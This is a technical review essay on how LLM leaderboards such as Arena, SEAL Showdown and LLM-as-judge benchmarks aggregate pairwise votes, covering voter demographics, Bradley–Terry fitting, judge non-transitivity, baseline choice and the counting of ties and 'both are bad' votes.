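*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that Arena ratings depend on who votes and what they ask. It uses 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with requests in 116 languages. Moondra and colleagues grouped the votes by language, language family, ten types of task, and combinations of language and task. They dropped groups with fewer than 50 votes and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each remaining group, which gave 389 rankings including the global one.

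Moondra and colleagues then measured each ranking's spread, the distance between its highest and lowest rating. The global ranking runs from 1144 to 867, a spread of 277 points. Grouping votes by task alone changed the spread little, but grouping them by language produced spreads they report as two orders of magnitude larger. They conclude that people who write in the same language largely agree, and that the global ranking hides this agreement by averaging across languages.

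Small groups are a more likely explanation for much of this. A hundred times 277 points is nearly 28,000, a gap that would make the votes practically certain, and no group of people is that unanimous. With 50 votes and 52 models, each model appears in about two votes on average. A model that wins both has no finite best-fitting rating, because raising its rating always improves the fit. The study includes randomly chosen groups for comparison, and their spreads are much smaller, but it doesn't state how many votes each random group held. Unless the random groups were the same size, the comparison can't show whether the larger spreads come from agreement among voters or from having too few votes.

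Two other figures from the study are less damaging than they sound. About 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair (the abstract gives nearly two-thirds). The same share would cancel if everyone had the same preferences and chose the better model 64% of the time, as expected with a 100-point gap, because the 36% of votes for the other model would cancel another 36%. The study also reports that a 50-point lead implies a 53% chance of winning, but the correct figure is 57%. Its conversion table uses powers of e, while Arena's scale uses powers of 10.

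Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, against 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. This test is too easy because it picks the most favorable ranking after seeing each vote. A ranking with enormous gaps between models, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote even if the voters had chosen at random. The five rankings also come from the same votes they cover.

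Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used the same public release but kept only the four largest languages and 23 models. Of the 253 pairs of models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 showed the most disagreement. English-language votes favored Opus, while Chinese, Polish and Russian votes favored Gemini. However, this is the most extreme pair, and those majorities rest on 54 votes in English, 5 in Chinese, 17 in Polish and 10 in Russian.

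Their test on held-out votes is more convincing. They searched for the mixture of models that would do best in its worst language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wins on the pooled votes, but the mixture they found included several models. On the held-out votes, this mixture did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the worst-served languages and slightly worse in the best-served ones. So some of the difference between languages seems to be real, though much smaller than the raw spreads suggest.

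### Leaderboards that know who is voting

Arena's public data don't identify voters, so language is only a rough stand-in for who they are. Scale AI, which sells data labeling and model evaluation to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, that has data on who its voters are. People who work for Scale get free use of many models in a chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare two answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), each verified person has one account, the median age is 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. The ratings also adjust for style.

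In its launch post, *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), Scale makes the case for its own product by criticizing leaderboards that lump all users together. It reports that ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude on the other continents, with Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. But Scale ranks one model above another only if their margins of error don't overlap. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users (8.6% and 2.1%), so their margins should be the widest and ties the most common. Gemini's tie for first there may reflect a shortage of votes rather than a difference in taste.

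In a later analysis from Scale, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) formally tested whether letting ratings vary by profession improves the fit to 108,176 comparisons. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the improvement was 392.62, where chance alone would give about 209 (p < 0.001). It was still 304.65 after they allowed for the topic of the request. On coding requests, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries higher than other users did.

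The effect of profession is therefore detectable but small. Averaged over all pairs and professions, the improvement beyond chance corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted shares, similar to the misfit that Xing found from cycles. The error can be larger for particular pairs.

Voters' age seems to affect model rankings more than their other traits do in HUMAINE, a study by the research-recruitment company Prolific. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who report the study in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models over at least three turns of conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These figures somewhat overstate the differences between groups, because many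 of the lower-placed models were too close to separate.

The same model can rank very differently in two projects that collect votes from different people. Mistral's Magistral Medium, released in June 2025, came just below the top two in HUMAINE, and first among Americans aged 18 to 34. The same version came last of 52 in the Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analyzed. The projects also differ in their opponents, conversation lengths and possibly model settings, so the difference in voters may not fully explain the gap.

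### Giving large minorities a place near the top

Pairwise votes can't always show whether a ranking ignores a minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, users hold ten different rankings. The votes on every pair are identical in the two populations, so Bradley–Terry gives the same order, a to f. The top three include every user's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

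The remedy is to require local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of the users. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to each of a, b and c, so the top three are not locally stable. A ranking is stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an approximately stable set always exists and can be found by asking users to compare models. Their procedure picks about k/2 models that suit most users, sets those users aside, picks about k/4 models for the rest, and so on. Each round adds about half as many models as the one before, but leaves only about a quarter as many unsatisfied users. The share of users who could object therefore shrinks with each round, and in total at most about 16/k of the users can prefer the same outside model to the whole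 set. To get a full ranking, the procedure joins sets that double in size, which raises the bound to about 64/k.

These bounds are uninformative for short lists, because 16/k is at least 100% of users when k is 16 or less. The procedure did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading Arena models and simulated a group of users for each of the 20 largest categories of request, using that category's Bradley–Terry ranking as the group's typical preferences. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the pooled Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five, while the new rankings were stable throughout. But real people make many kinds of requests, so the simulated groups may be more sharply divided than Arena's visitors.

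A ranking that stays stable across voters and prompts helps someone choose a shortlist of models for a varied public. It gives only the models' order, not the rating gaps between them, so it can't be converted into task success.

### Estimating each voter's reliability

Another approach keeps one rating per model but lets voters count differently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter v a reliability θ:

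log-odds(voter v prefers i to j) = θ_v × (R_i − R_j)

A voter with a large reliability θ nearly always chooses the higher-rated model, one with θ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative θ tends to choose the lower-rated model. The software fits the ratings and the reliabilities together.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 33,000 Arena votes from 2023. They kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. Predictions improved slightly, with the chance of correctly telling a win from a loss rising from 0.750 to 0.758, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deliberately corrupted some voters' choices, the method identified those voters with about 90% accuracy.

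But a voter's reliability term θ measures agreement with the overall ranking, which is the same as reliability only if there is one right ranking. Suppose 60% of voters favor A over B at odds of ten to one, and 40% favor B at the same odds. Pooling the votes without reliability terms gives A a lead of 57 points. With those terms, the 40% get a negative θ, and A's lead becomes 400 points, the same as among the majority alone. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding voters with negative scores. Excluding them here would remove everyone who sincerely prefers B.

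### What each choice costs in votes

For two models of similar strength, a rating gap with a 95% margin of 20 points takes about 1,160 decisive head-to-head votes. The other choices multiply that number:

| Choice | What it describes | Decisive votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled rating | The site's own mix of people and requests | 1,160 |
| Separate ratings for ten equal groups | Each group or type of request | 11,600 |
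| Comparison of the gap in two groups | Whether the groups really differ | 4,640 |
| A reliability term for each voter | Voters weighted by their agreement with the ranking | 1,160 or more, from people who vote often |

The site needs more votes when groups are unequal in size. If a group makes up 2.1% of voters, as Oceania does among Scale's users, the site needs about 55,000 votes on the pair before that group's margin of error falls to 20 points. Estimating each voter's reliability also takes many votes from that person, but most people cast few. On SEAL Showdown, about 60% of users took part in three or fewer comparisons. Scale AI reports that people with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons, so a 50-vote minimum would discard nearly all the data.

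Petrova and colleagues use a compromise called partial pooling. Each group's rating starts from the overall rating and moves away only as far as the group's votes justify. Votes from the other groups make a small group's rating less noisy, but they can also make the group look more average than it is. Petrova and colleagues also weight the groups by census figures, so that the overall rating describes the public and not just the people who signed up.

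Weighting of this kind matters because pooling votes is often appropriate. A company choosing one model for all its customers wants to know which answer the average customer would prefer, and a pooled vote share estimates that. In the earlier example of the two unequal tastes, A's 142-point lead correctly predicts that A will take 69% of the votes, provided the customers resemble the voters, ask for similar things and vote at about the same time. Timing matters because voters become stricter over the years. The mistake is to read the 142 points as a difference in how often the two models succeed.

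## Checking ratings made by language-model judges

Human votes take time and money to collect, so developers often have a language model choose between the answers. Using a single judge avoids pooling votes from people with different tastes, but the judge's choices can still violate the product rule. Such violations matter more on automatic leaderboards than on Arena, because most automatic leaderboards never compare the ranked models with each other.

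### One baseline for every model

Comparing every model with one fixed baseline takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had each judge compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on 750 requests, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Comparing the other 21 models with one baseline would take 15,750. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic leaderboard with 805 requests, ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is also the judge.

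The judge then never compares A and B directly, so their result has to be inferred using the product rule. Suppose the ideal judge, who looks only at correctness, compares both with a baseline that completes 90% of its tasks. A wins 91.7% of the decisive verdicts and B wins 67.9%. Their log-odds against the baseline are 2.40 and 0.75, so the difference is the same 1.65 logits as before, or 287 points. Any other baseline would give the same difference. If the product rule fails, different baselines can give different gaps between A and B, and possibly a different order.

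### How often judges break the rule

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for non-transitive preferences in two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, using answers from 20 models in the AlpacaEval setting. The judge outputs the name of the answer it judges better, and its probabilities for the two names give a preference between 0 and 1. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four results.

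They then took three models at a time and classed each preference as a win, a loss or, between 0.475 and 0.525, a tie. Three comparisons can come out in 27 ways. Thirteen fit some ranking with ties allowed, and the other 14 count as "hard" non-transitive cases. Only two of those 14 are rock-paper-scissors cycles. The rest involve a tie, as when a judge can't separate A from B or B from C but prefers A to C. That is hardly irrational, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, only true cycles remain, and the rates fall sharply:

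| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Lower two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Upper two close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

A judge who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces far fewer, but Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because it falls back on fixed habits, such as favoring longer answers, and not because it judges well. A judge who always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so counting cycles can detect erratic judging but can't rule out bias.

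Later judges also produce cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates exclude triples in which two verdicts already rule out a cycle, so they are higher than they would be if calculated the way the table's rates are.

Xu and colleagues also measured "soft" deviations, which account for the strength of each preference. For each pair in a triple, they used the product rule to predict the preference from the other two pairs. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed preferences, which is zero when the two agree, and averaged the three results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the average was 0.112 for models far apart and 0.143 for close ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 however close the models were.

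Most of this disappears when the preferences are averaged over all 805 requests. No cycles remain among the 20 models' overall win rates, and the average soft deviation falls to 0.0004. Near an even split, this means that predicted shares are off by 2 or 3 percentage points, about as much as Xing found in human votes. Individual pairs can be further off. GPT-4-Turbo drew 50–50 with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Opus, a lead of 131 rating points, but it won 72%, a lead of 164.

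### The order of the answers

Language-model judges often favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three closely matched models, it kept all three of its preferences after the answers were swapped on only 217 of the 805 requests. The other 588 requests were order-sensitive, meaning that at least one preference changed. Only one of the 68 hard cases was among the 217 stable requests, a rate of 0.5%, compared with 11% among the order-sensitive ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, over 96% of requests were order-sensitive.

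Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of non-transitivity and that the judge's own reasoning is another. One case in 217 is weak evidence for the second claim. Position bias and non-transitivity could also occur together because both result from comparing answers of similar quality. When two answers are about equally good, their order can easily change the verdict, and so can anything else.

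Averaging verdicts over both orders still helps with GPT-4-Turbo, where it reduced hard cases by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. The reduction was smallest for the closest models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased hard cases because opposite verdicts averaged out to near-ties. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of hard cases from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria lowered the number only to 64.

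### Rankings under different baselines

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters by using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings had 61% of the models in the same place.

This is a demanding test, since a single swap between neighbors changes the rank of two models. Sampling error must also account for some of the changes, because with 805 requests, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to 3.5 percentage points. The result shows that a model's place in such a ranking can easily change, but not that large gaps between models reverse.

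As a remedy, they propose a round-robin that compares every model with every other, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They compared the resulting order with Arena's by Spearman rank correlation, which is 100% for identical orders and around zero for unrelated ones. Without an adjustment for answer length, the correlation was 85.4%, up from 81.4% for AlpacaEval. With the adjustment, it was 96.4%, up from 95.0%.

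The second gain is small, given that the round-robin takes 190 matches instead of 19. Most of it comes from one model, Qwen1.5 72B, which ranked seventh on AlpacaEval, ninth in the round-robin and eleventh on Arena. A different set of 20 models could easily have given a larger gain or none.

### A Swiss-style tournament

Xu and colleagues also propose a cheaper schedule, modeled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

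1. Start the ranking with one randomly chosen model.
2. Pick a new model and set its number of matches to the base-2 logarithm of the number already ranked, rounded up, with a minimum of one.
3. Play the first match against a random ranked model, on all the requests, and refit the Bradley–Terry strengths.
4. Play the next match against the ranked model whose strength is now closest to the newcomer's, leaving out earlier opponents, and refit. Repeat until the newcomer has played all its matches.
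5. Add it to the ranking and return to step 2.

Adding the twentieth model takes five matches instead of 19, and the whole tournament takes 65 instead of 190. This shorter schedule's correlation with Arena was nearly identical to the full round-robin's. But it mostly pairs close opponents, where hard cases are most common, and when the product rule fails, the choice of opponents affects the ratings. It is better for finding a model's rank than for measuring its lead over a particular rival.

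Even the results of a full round-robin depend on how the models generated their answers. A language model picks each word partly at random. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave the competing models the same random numbers for these picks. This leaves each model's own success rate unchanged but makes similar models succeed and fail together more often. With GPT-4o as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place when their random numbers were independent, but the original ranked above the copy when the numbers were the same.

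### Which baselines separate the field

For anyone who does use a single baseline, a model of middling strength works best. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried all 22 of their models as baselines with five different judges, and compared each resulting ranking with the same judge's full round-robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking ordered 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the round-robin. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 such pairs. Weak baselines also did badly.

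The strongest model makes a poor baseline because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, so those requests gave no information about how the other models rank. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative about two models if the two get different results against the baseline. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any baseline.

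The same problem appears in the margins of error. Suppose two equally strong models each get 750 decisive, independent verdicts against a baseline. If each model wins half of its verdicts, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their ratings is 35 points. If each wins only 10%, the margin is 59 points. Comparing the two models directly would give a margin of 25 points with 750 verdicts instead of 1,500.

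Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark in this study, is too small to compare closely matched models reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it would need 1,012 requests with the best baseline, or 1,372 with o3 as the baseline, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 advantage.

The best baseline depends on which models are competing, but a small trial can find it. With eight or more models, the baselines' informativeness on 10 requests had a correlation above 0.91 with their informativeness on the full set. A middling baseline reduces noise but doesn't make the judge's ratings follow the product rule.

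### How closely judge-made ratings match human ones

In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 Arena comparisons with verdicts from a language model and refitted the ratings. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability that the higher-scoring answer wins: 57% for a one-point difference and 94% for a nine-point difference. For 20 models, the resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average.

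Some of the 54-point error is sampling noise, since 100 to 200 comparisons per model give a standard error of roughly 25 to 35 points. Ratings with an error this large can place a new model roughly, but they can't separate the leading models, which are often only a few points apart.

Agreement on single votes is much weaker. Lushtaku and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.11 to 0.17 for prompted judges. In an even two-way choice, 0.17 would mean agreeing 58.5% of the time. People may not do much better, since the researchers reached only 0.2 when they relabeled 200 comparisons. Across the 20 models, the judges' rank correlations with Arena were 0.67 to 0.78. These are well below the figures for AlpacaEval, probably because the models are closer in strength.

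Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the gaps between models. In the length-controlled round-robin of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o leads Mistral 7B by 280 points, compared with 195 on Arena, and Vicuna 13B by 427 points, compared with 202. The two leaderboards rank models in almost exactly the same order, but converting their gaps into task success would give very different results.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) multiply the strength gap between two models by each judge's sensitivity γ, much as Liu and colleagues did with a voter's reliability θ. In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. For a strength gap worth 100 points at γ = 1, the most sensitive judge would choose the better model 88% of the time and the least sensitive 51%. Treating these judges as equally sensitive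 biases the ratings, and adding more verdicts narrows the margins of error without removing the bias.

The verdicts determine only the product of a judge's sensitivity, γ, and the strength gap, so doubling every γ and halving every gap would change no prediction. The size of a gap therefore depends on a convention. With a single judge, the convention is to set γ = 1, which makes the judge's sensitivity part of the ratings. Like θ, γ measures agreement with the shared ranking, not whether the judge is right.

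All the comparisons with Arena above also measure only how well judges agree with human voters. If voters and judges both like long, confident answers, their ratings will agree even when those answers are wrong, so agreement doesn't show that either set of ratings tracks task success.

### Judges weaker than the models they compare

Leaderboards often keep the same judge for years while models improve, so the judge may end up comparing answers it could not have written. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests such judges using measured task success instead of votes. Judges from one half-year compared newer models' work with that of older models of known ability, seeing only easy tasks that the models had solved correctly. The researchers then used the judges' verdicts to predict each newer model's ability on harder tasks.

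The predictions were fairly good, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model equals the older models' average. The error didn't grow as the new models pulled further ahead of the old ones.

The first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were the exception in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underrated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If a unit is one logit, as in the Rasch model, that is more than the difference between A's 99% and B's 95%. Hiding the working from the judges reduced the squared error by only about half. A change in how models work seems to be a bigger problem for older judges than an increase in ability.

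These judges had two advantages over AlpacaEval's judge. The researchers calibrated their verdicts against known abilities, and the judges saw the models' working and tool use as well as their messages. Removing the working tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the messages, which are what users normally read, made no significant difference in any field.

Some evidence also suggests that judges do worse on requests they can't handle themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model judged pairs of answers from a smaller one, where only one answer in each pair drew on a user's feedback. It chose that answer 15.5 percentage points less often on requests where it had failed to improve an answer without feedback. Counting that choice as correct assumes that the answer with feedback was better.

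### Running the checks

Rating ten models on 500 requests by comparing all 45 pairs in both orders takes 45,000 verdicts. Lushtaku and colleagues report a cost of $0.25 per thousand verdicts for Gemma 4 31B, which comes to about $11. With so few models, there is little reason to compare each one only with a single baseline.

1. Swap the order. Show every pair of answers both ways, average the two verdicts, and record how often the preference flips. If it flips on most requests even when the models are far apart, replace the judge.
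2. Vary the baseline. From the full set of verdicts, compute the gap between the two models of interest through each of the other eight, and check whether these gaps agree within their margins. If a full round-robin is too expensive, run a 10-request trial to find two or three informative baselines, and use them all.
3. Count the cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces this test of a judge to the statisticians Kendall and Smith. Ten models form 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be cycles, and a coin-tossing judge would average 30. Their consistency coefficient is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum, so the coin-tosser scores 0.25 and a judge without cycles scores 1. Compute it for each request, then apply the loop test to the log-odds pooled over all requests.
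4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model last. Estimate the margins by resampling whole requests, because verdicts on the same request are not independent. If the fitted gap between two models still differs from their head-to-head lead by more than the margins allow, use the head-to-head lead.

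## Deciding what ties and "both are bad" votes count for

The earlier checks mostly set aside ties and "both are bad" votes, but a leaderboard needs a rule for counting them. On Arena, they make up over a third of all votes. Depending on the rule, the same votes between A and B give A a lead of either 287 points or 14.

### Three treatments of an undecided vote

The simplest treatment is to drop undecided votes and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the rest. If A takes a share d of the decisive votes, then

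lead = 400 × log10(d / (1 − d))

The second treatment gives each model half a win for every undecided vote. If u is the undecided share, A's score (its wins plus half the undecided votes, as a share of all votes) is

s = (1 − u) × d + u/2 = 1/2 + (1 − u)(d − 1/2)

and s replaces d in the formula for the lead. Undecided votes pull the score towards 50%, so the lead shrinks as they become more common.

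The third treatment gives undecided votes a probability of their own. Ameli and colleagues start from two classic formulas of this kind. In Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference between the answers is below a threshold η. With x as the gap in strength, in logits,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − x))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + x))

and ties take the remaining probability. Davidson's formula, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option, with the three outcomes in the proportions

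A wins : B wins : tie = e^(x/2) : e^(−x/2) : ν

where ν sets how common ties are. The first proportion divided by the second is e^x, so for a single pair Davidson's formula gives the same lead as dropping the undecided votes. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, the log-odds in the decisive votes lie between x and 2x, and they approach 2x when nearly every vote is a tie.

In the running example of 10,000 tasks, the ideal judge casts 495 votes for A, 95 for B and 9,410 undecided votes. The four rules turn these into quite different leads:

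| Rule for undecided votes | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 287 points |
| Davidson's tie term (ν = 43) | 287 points |
| Rao and Kupper's threshold (η = 3.8) | 147 points |
| Half a win each | 14 points |

Both tie formulas reproduce these votes exactly, but one gives a gap of 287 points and the other a gap of 147. So the votes on a single pair can't show which formula is right, and gaps from the two formulas aren't comparable.

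### The rule Arena uses

Arena almost certainly still gives each model half a win for a tie. Ameli and colleagues attribute this rule to the platform's 2024 founding paper, and Bakshi and colleagues still label it as Arena's in November 2026. Arena says its public *Leaderboard Changelog* includes every change of method since July 2025. Up to October 26, 2026, the log lists new weights, error margins and filters, but no new rule for ties. The open-source ranking software that the company released under its earlier name, LMArena, has a Bradley–Terry model with optional extra terms and no separate formula for ties.

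"Both are bad" most likely counts the same as a tie, which is how Chen and colleagues compute their own ratings. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry for votes from 2025, a tie is instead worth 0.5 and "both are bad" is worth 0, like a loss. That makes sense for measuring how often a model satisfies people, but it doesn't work in a Bradley–Terry fit, where two models can't both lose the same vote.

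### What half wins measure in the ideal case

With the ideal judge, A gets a full win when only A is right, and half a win when both models are right or both are wrong. If the outcomes are independent, its score is

s = pA(1 − pB) + 1/2 × [pA pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB)]

Multiplying this out leaves

s = 1/2 + (pA − pB)/2

A's score therefore depends only on the difference between the two success rates, and with D = pA − pB the lead is

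lead = 400 × log10((1 + D) / (1 − D))

For small differences in success rate, the lead is about 3.5 rating points per percentage point. If A succeeds 99% of the time and B 95%, A scores 52% and leads by 14 rating points.

| Success rates | Lead with undecided votes dropped | Lead with half wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 241 | 108 |
| 54% and 50% | 28 | 14 |
| 99% and 95% | 287 | 14 |
| 99.9% and 99.5% | 280 | 1.4 |

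In the last two rows, the weaker model fails five times as often as the stronger one. Dropping the undecided votes gives nearly the same lead in both rows, but counting them as half wins makes the lead ten times smaller in one row than in the other. As models' success rates approach 100%, counting undecided votes as half wins shrinks the gap between the models toward zero, even if one still fails several times as often as the other.

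Counting ties as half wins also breaks the product rule, even with this perfect judge. If three models succeed on 80%, 50% and 20% of tasks, the first leads the second by 107.5 points, and the second leads the third by the same amount. Under the product rule the first would lead the third by 215 points, but it leads by 241. The discrepancy is negligible among models with similar success rates.

Counting undecided votes as half wins does have two advantages. First, the score is 1/2 + (pA − pB)/2 however much the models' failures overlap, because it depends only on the difference between the share of tasks that A alone gets right and the share that B alone gets right. In the earlier example where A and B failed on the same hard tasks, the lead rose from 287 to 382 points when only decisive votes counted, but it stays at 14 with half wins. Second, half wins don't make it harder to tell which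 model is ahead. After 1,000 votes on the running pair, A's lead is 14 points with a margin of error of about 5, compared with 287 points and a margin of about 120 if the fit drops undecided votes.

Someone who wants to know how many more customers would get a right answer from A might even prefer the half-win score, since it translates directly into 4 more in every 100. But the gap in that score is not a gap in task-success log-odds, and converting it as one would make A and B look almost interchangeable.

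### What leads voters to call a tie

Counting an undecided vote as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such votes depend more on the request than on the models' relative ability. Even if one model is better, both will get an easy question right, and both will give the same answer when a question has only one answer.

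They used three public sets of Arena votes, on ordinary chat (106,000 votes), web search (24,000) and questions about images (30,000). In each set, between 30% and 40% of the votes were undecided. That is too many to be plain ties alone, so the figure presumably includes "both are bad" votes. They ran four rating systems through each set in order, predicting every vote as a win, loss or draw before updating the ratings. Then they repeated the run without updating the ratings after undecided votes, but still scored the predictions on all votes.

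Ignoring the undecided votes raised accuracy, in relative terms, by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a chess rating system) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (a video game rating system). On the search votes, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain doesn't come from having less data.

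The improvement is real but small. When predicting only who wins a decisive vote, which depends on the models' order and not on the size of the gaps between their ratings, the median relative gain was 0.7%, or less than half a percentage point. All four systems updated their ratings after each vote, and Elo, the least stable of them, gained the most. Arena fits all the votes at once, so its order would probably improve by less.

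Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity to see what undecided votes depend on. The easiest requests were 1.37 times as likely to end in an undecided vote, and the most objective ones 1.35 times. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Undecided votes were less common only among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, and by just 4% to 11%.

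If 35% of votes are normally undecided, a rate 1.37 times as high is 48%. Voters therefore still picked a winner on about half of the easiest requests, where an ideal judge would nearly always vote "tie".

Ameli and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion and keep the ties. On 1.37 million Arena votes, the formulas of Davidson and of Rao and Kupper, which each use a single tie parameter for the whole leaderboard, were off by more than 10% on ties. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair of models its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each model. This reduced the error on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar factor.

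Much of that improvement comes from sheer flexibility. Their preferred version has 20 tie numbers for each of 129 models, or 2,580 in all, to describe 3,455 pairs. Bakshi and colleagues describe its results on held-out votes as mixed. Still, the idea of adding up contributions from the two models is sound, and even the ideal judge would require something like it. In Davidson's formula, that judge's votes give

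ν = e^m + e^(−m)

where m is the average of the two models' success logits. For A and B, ν is 43. For a pair at 84% and 50%, which has the same gap in logits, it is only 2.7. One tie parameter can't serve both pairs, but once both models succeed on most tasks, ln ν is close to m, which is half of one model's logit plus half of the other's.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether undecided votes are worth using, but they don't quite test the same thing. Only 20.4% of the votes in Ameli and colleagues' data are ties, which suggests that they left out "both are bad" votes. Ameli and colleagues also mainly judge how well a formula fits the votes, whereas Tang and colleagues judge predictions of the next vote.

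Both classic formulas also make ties most common between equally strong models, and Tang and colleagues found little sign of this. But the predicted effect is small. If 35% of votes between equal models are undecided, then for models 200 points apart on decisive votes, Davidson's formula predicts 32% and Rao and Kupper's predicts 30%. A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from what Tang and colleagues observed, so their result is only weak evidence against the formulas.

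How ties and "both are bad" votes are counted affects the gaps between models' ratings more than the models' order. When every pair of models has the same number of votes, Davidson's formula with one tie parameter gives the same order as counting each tie as half a win, because both methods rely on each model's wins plus half its ties. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings from decisive votes alone and their ratings with ties as half wins, but a correlation doesn't measure how wide the gaps are.

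### Rising standards and "both are bad"

With the ideal judge, counting "both are bad" votes separately from ties would yield both models' success rates, which a rating gap alone can't provide. In the running example, A alone is right 495 times and both models are wrong 5 times. That ratio is 99 to 1, exactly A's odds of success. B alone is right 95 times, and 95 to 5 gives B's odds, 19 to 1. This method requires that the models fail independently and that voters press "both are bad" whenever both answers are wrong, and only then.

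Arena's votes don't fit that description. In votes between unchanged models in 2023 and 2024, the stronger model won roughly 43% and the weaker 21%, while 19% were ties and 17% were "both are bad". The same calculation gives success rates of about 71% and 55%, which would make ties three times as common as "both are bad" votes, but the two are almost equally common.

The button's meaning also changes over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions. These were either dated releases that the developer presents as unchanging or models whose weights are public. They fitted

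chance of "both are bad" = level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

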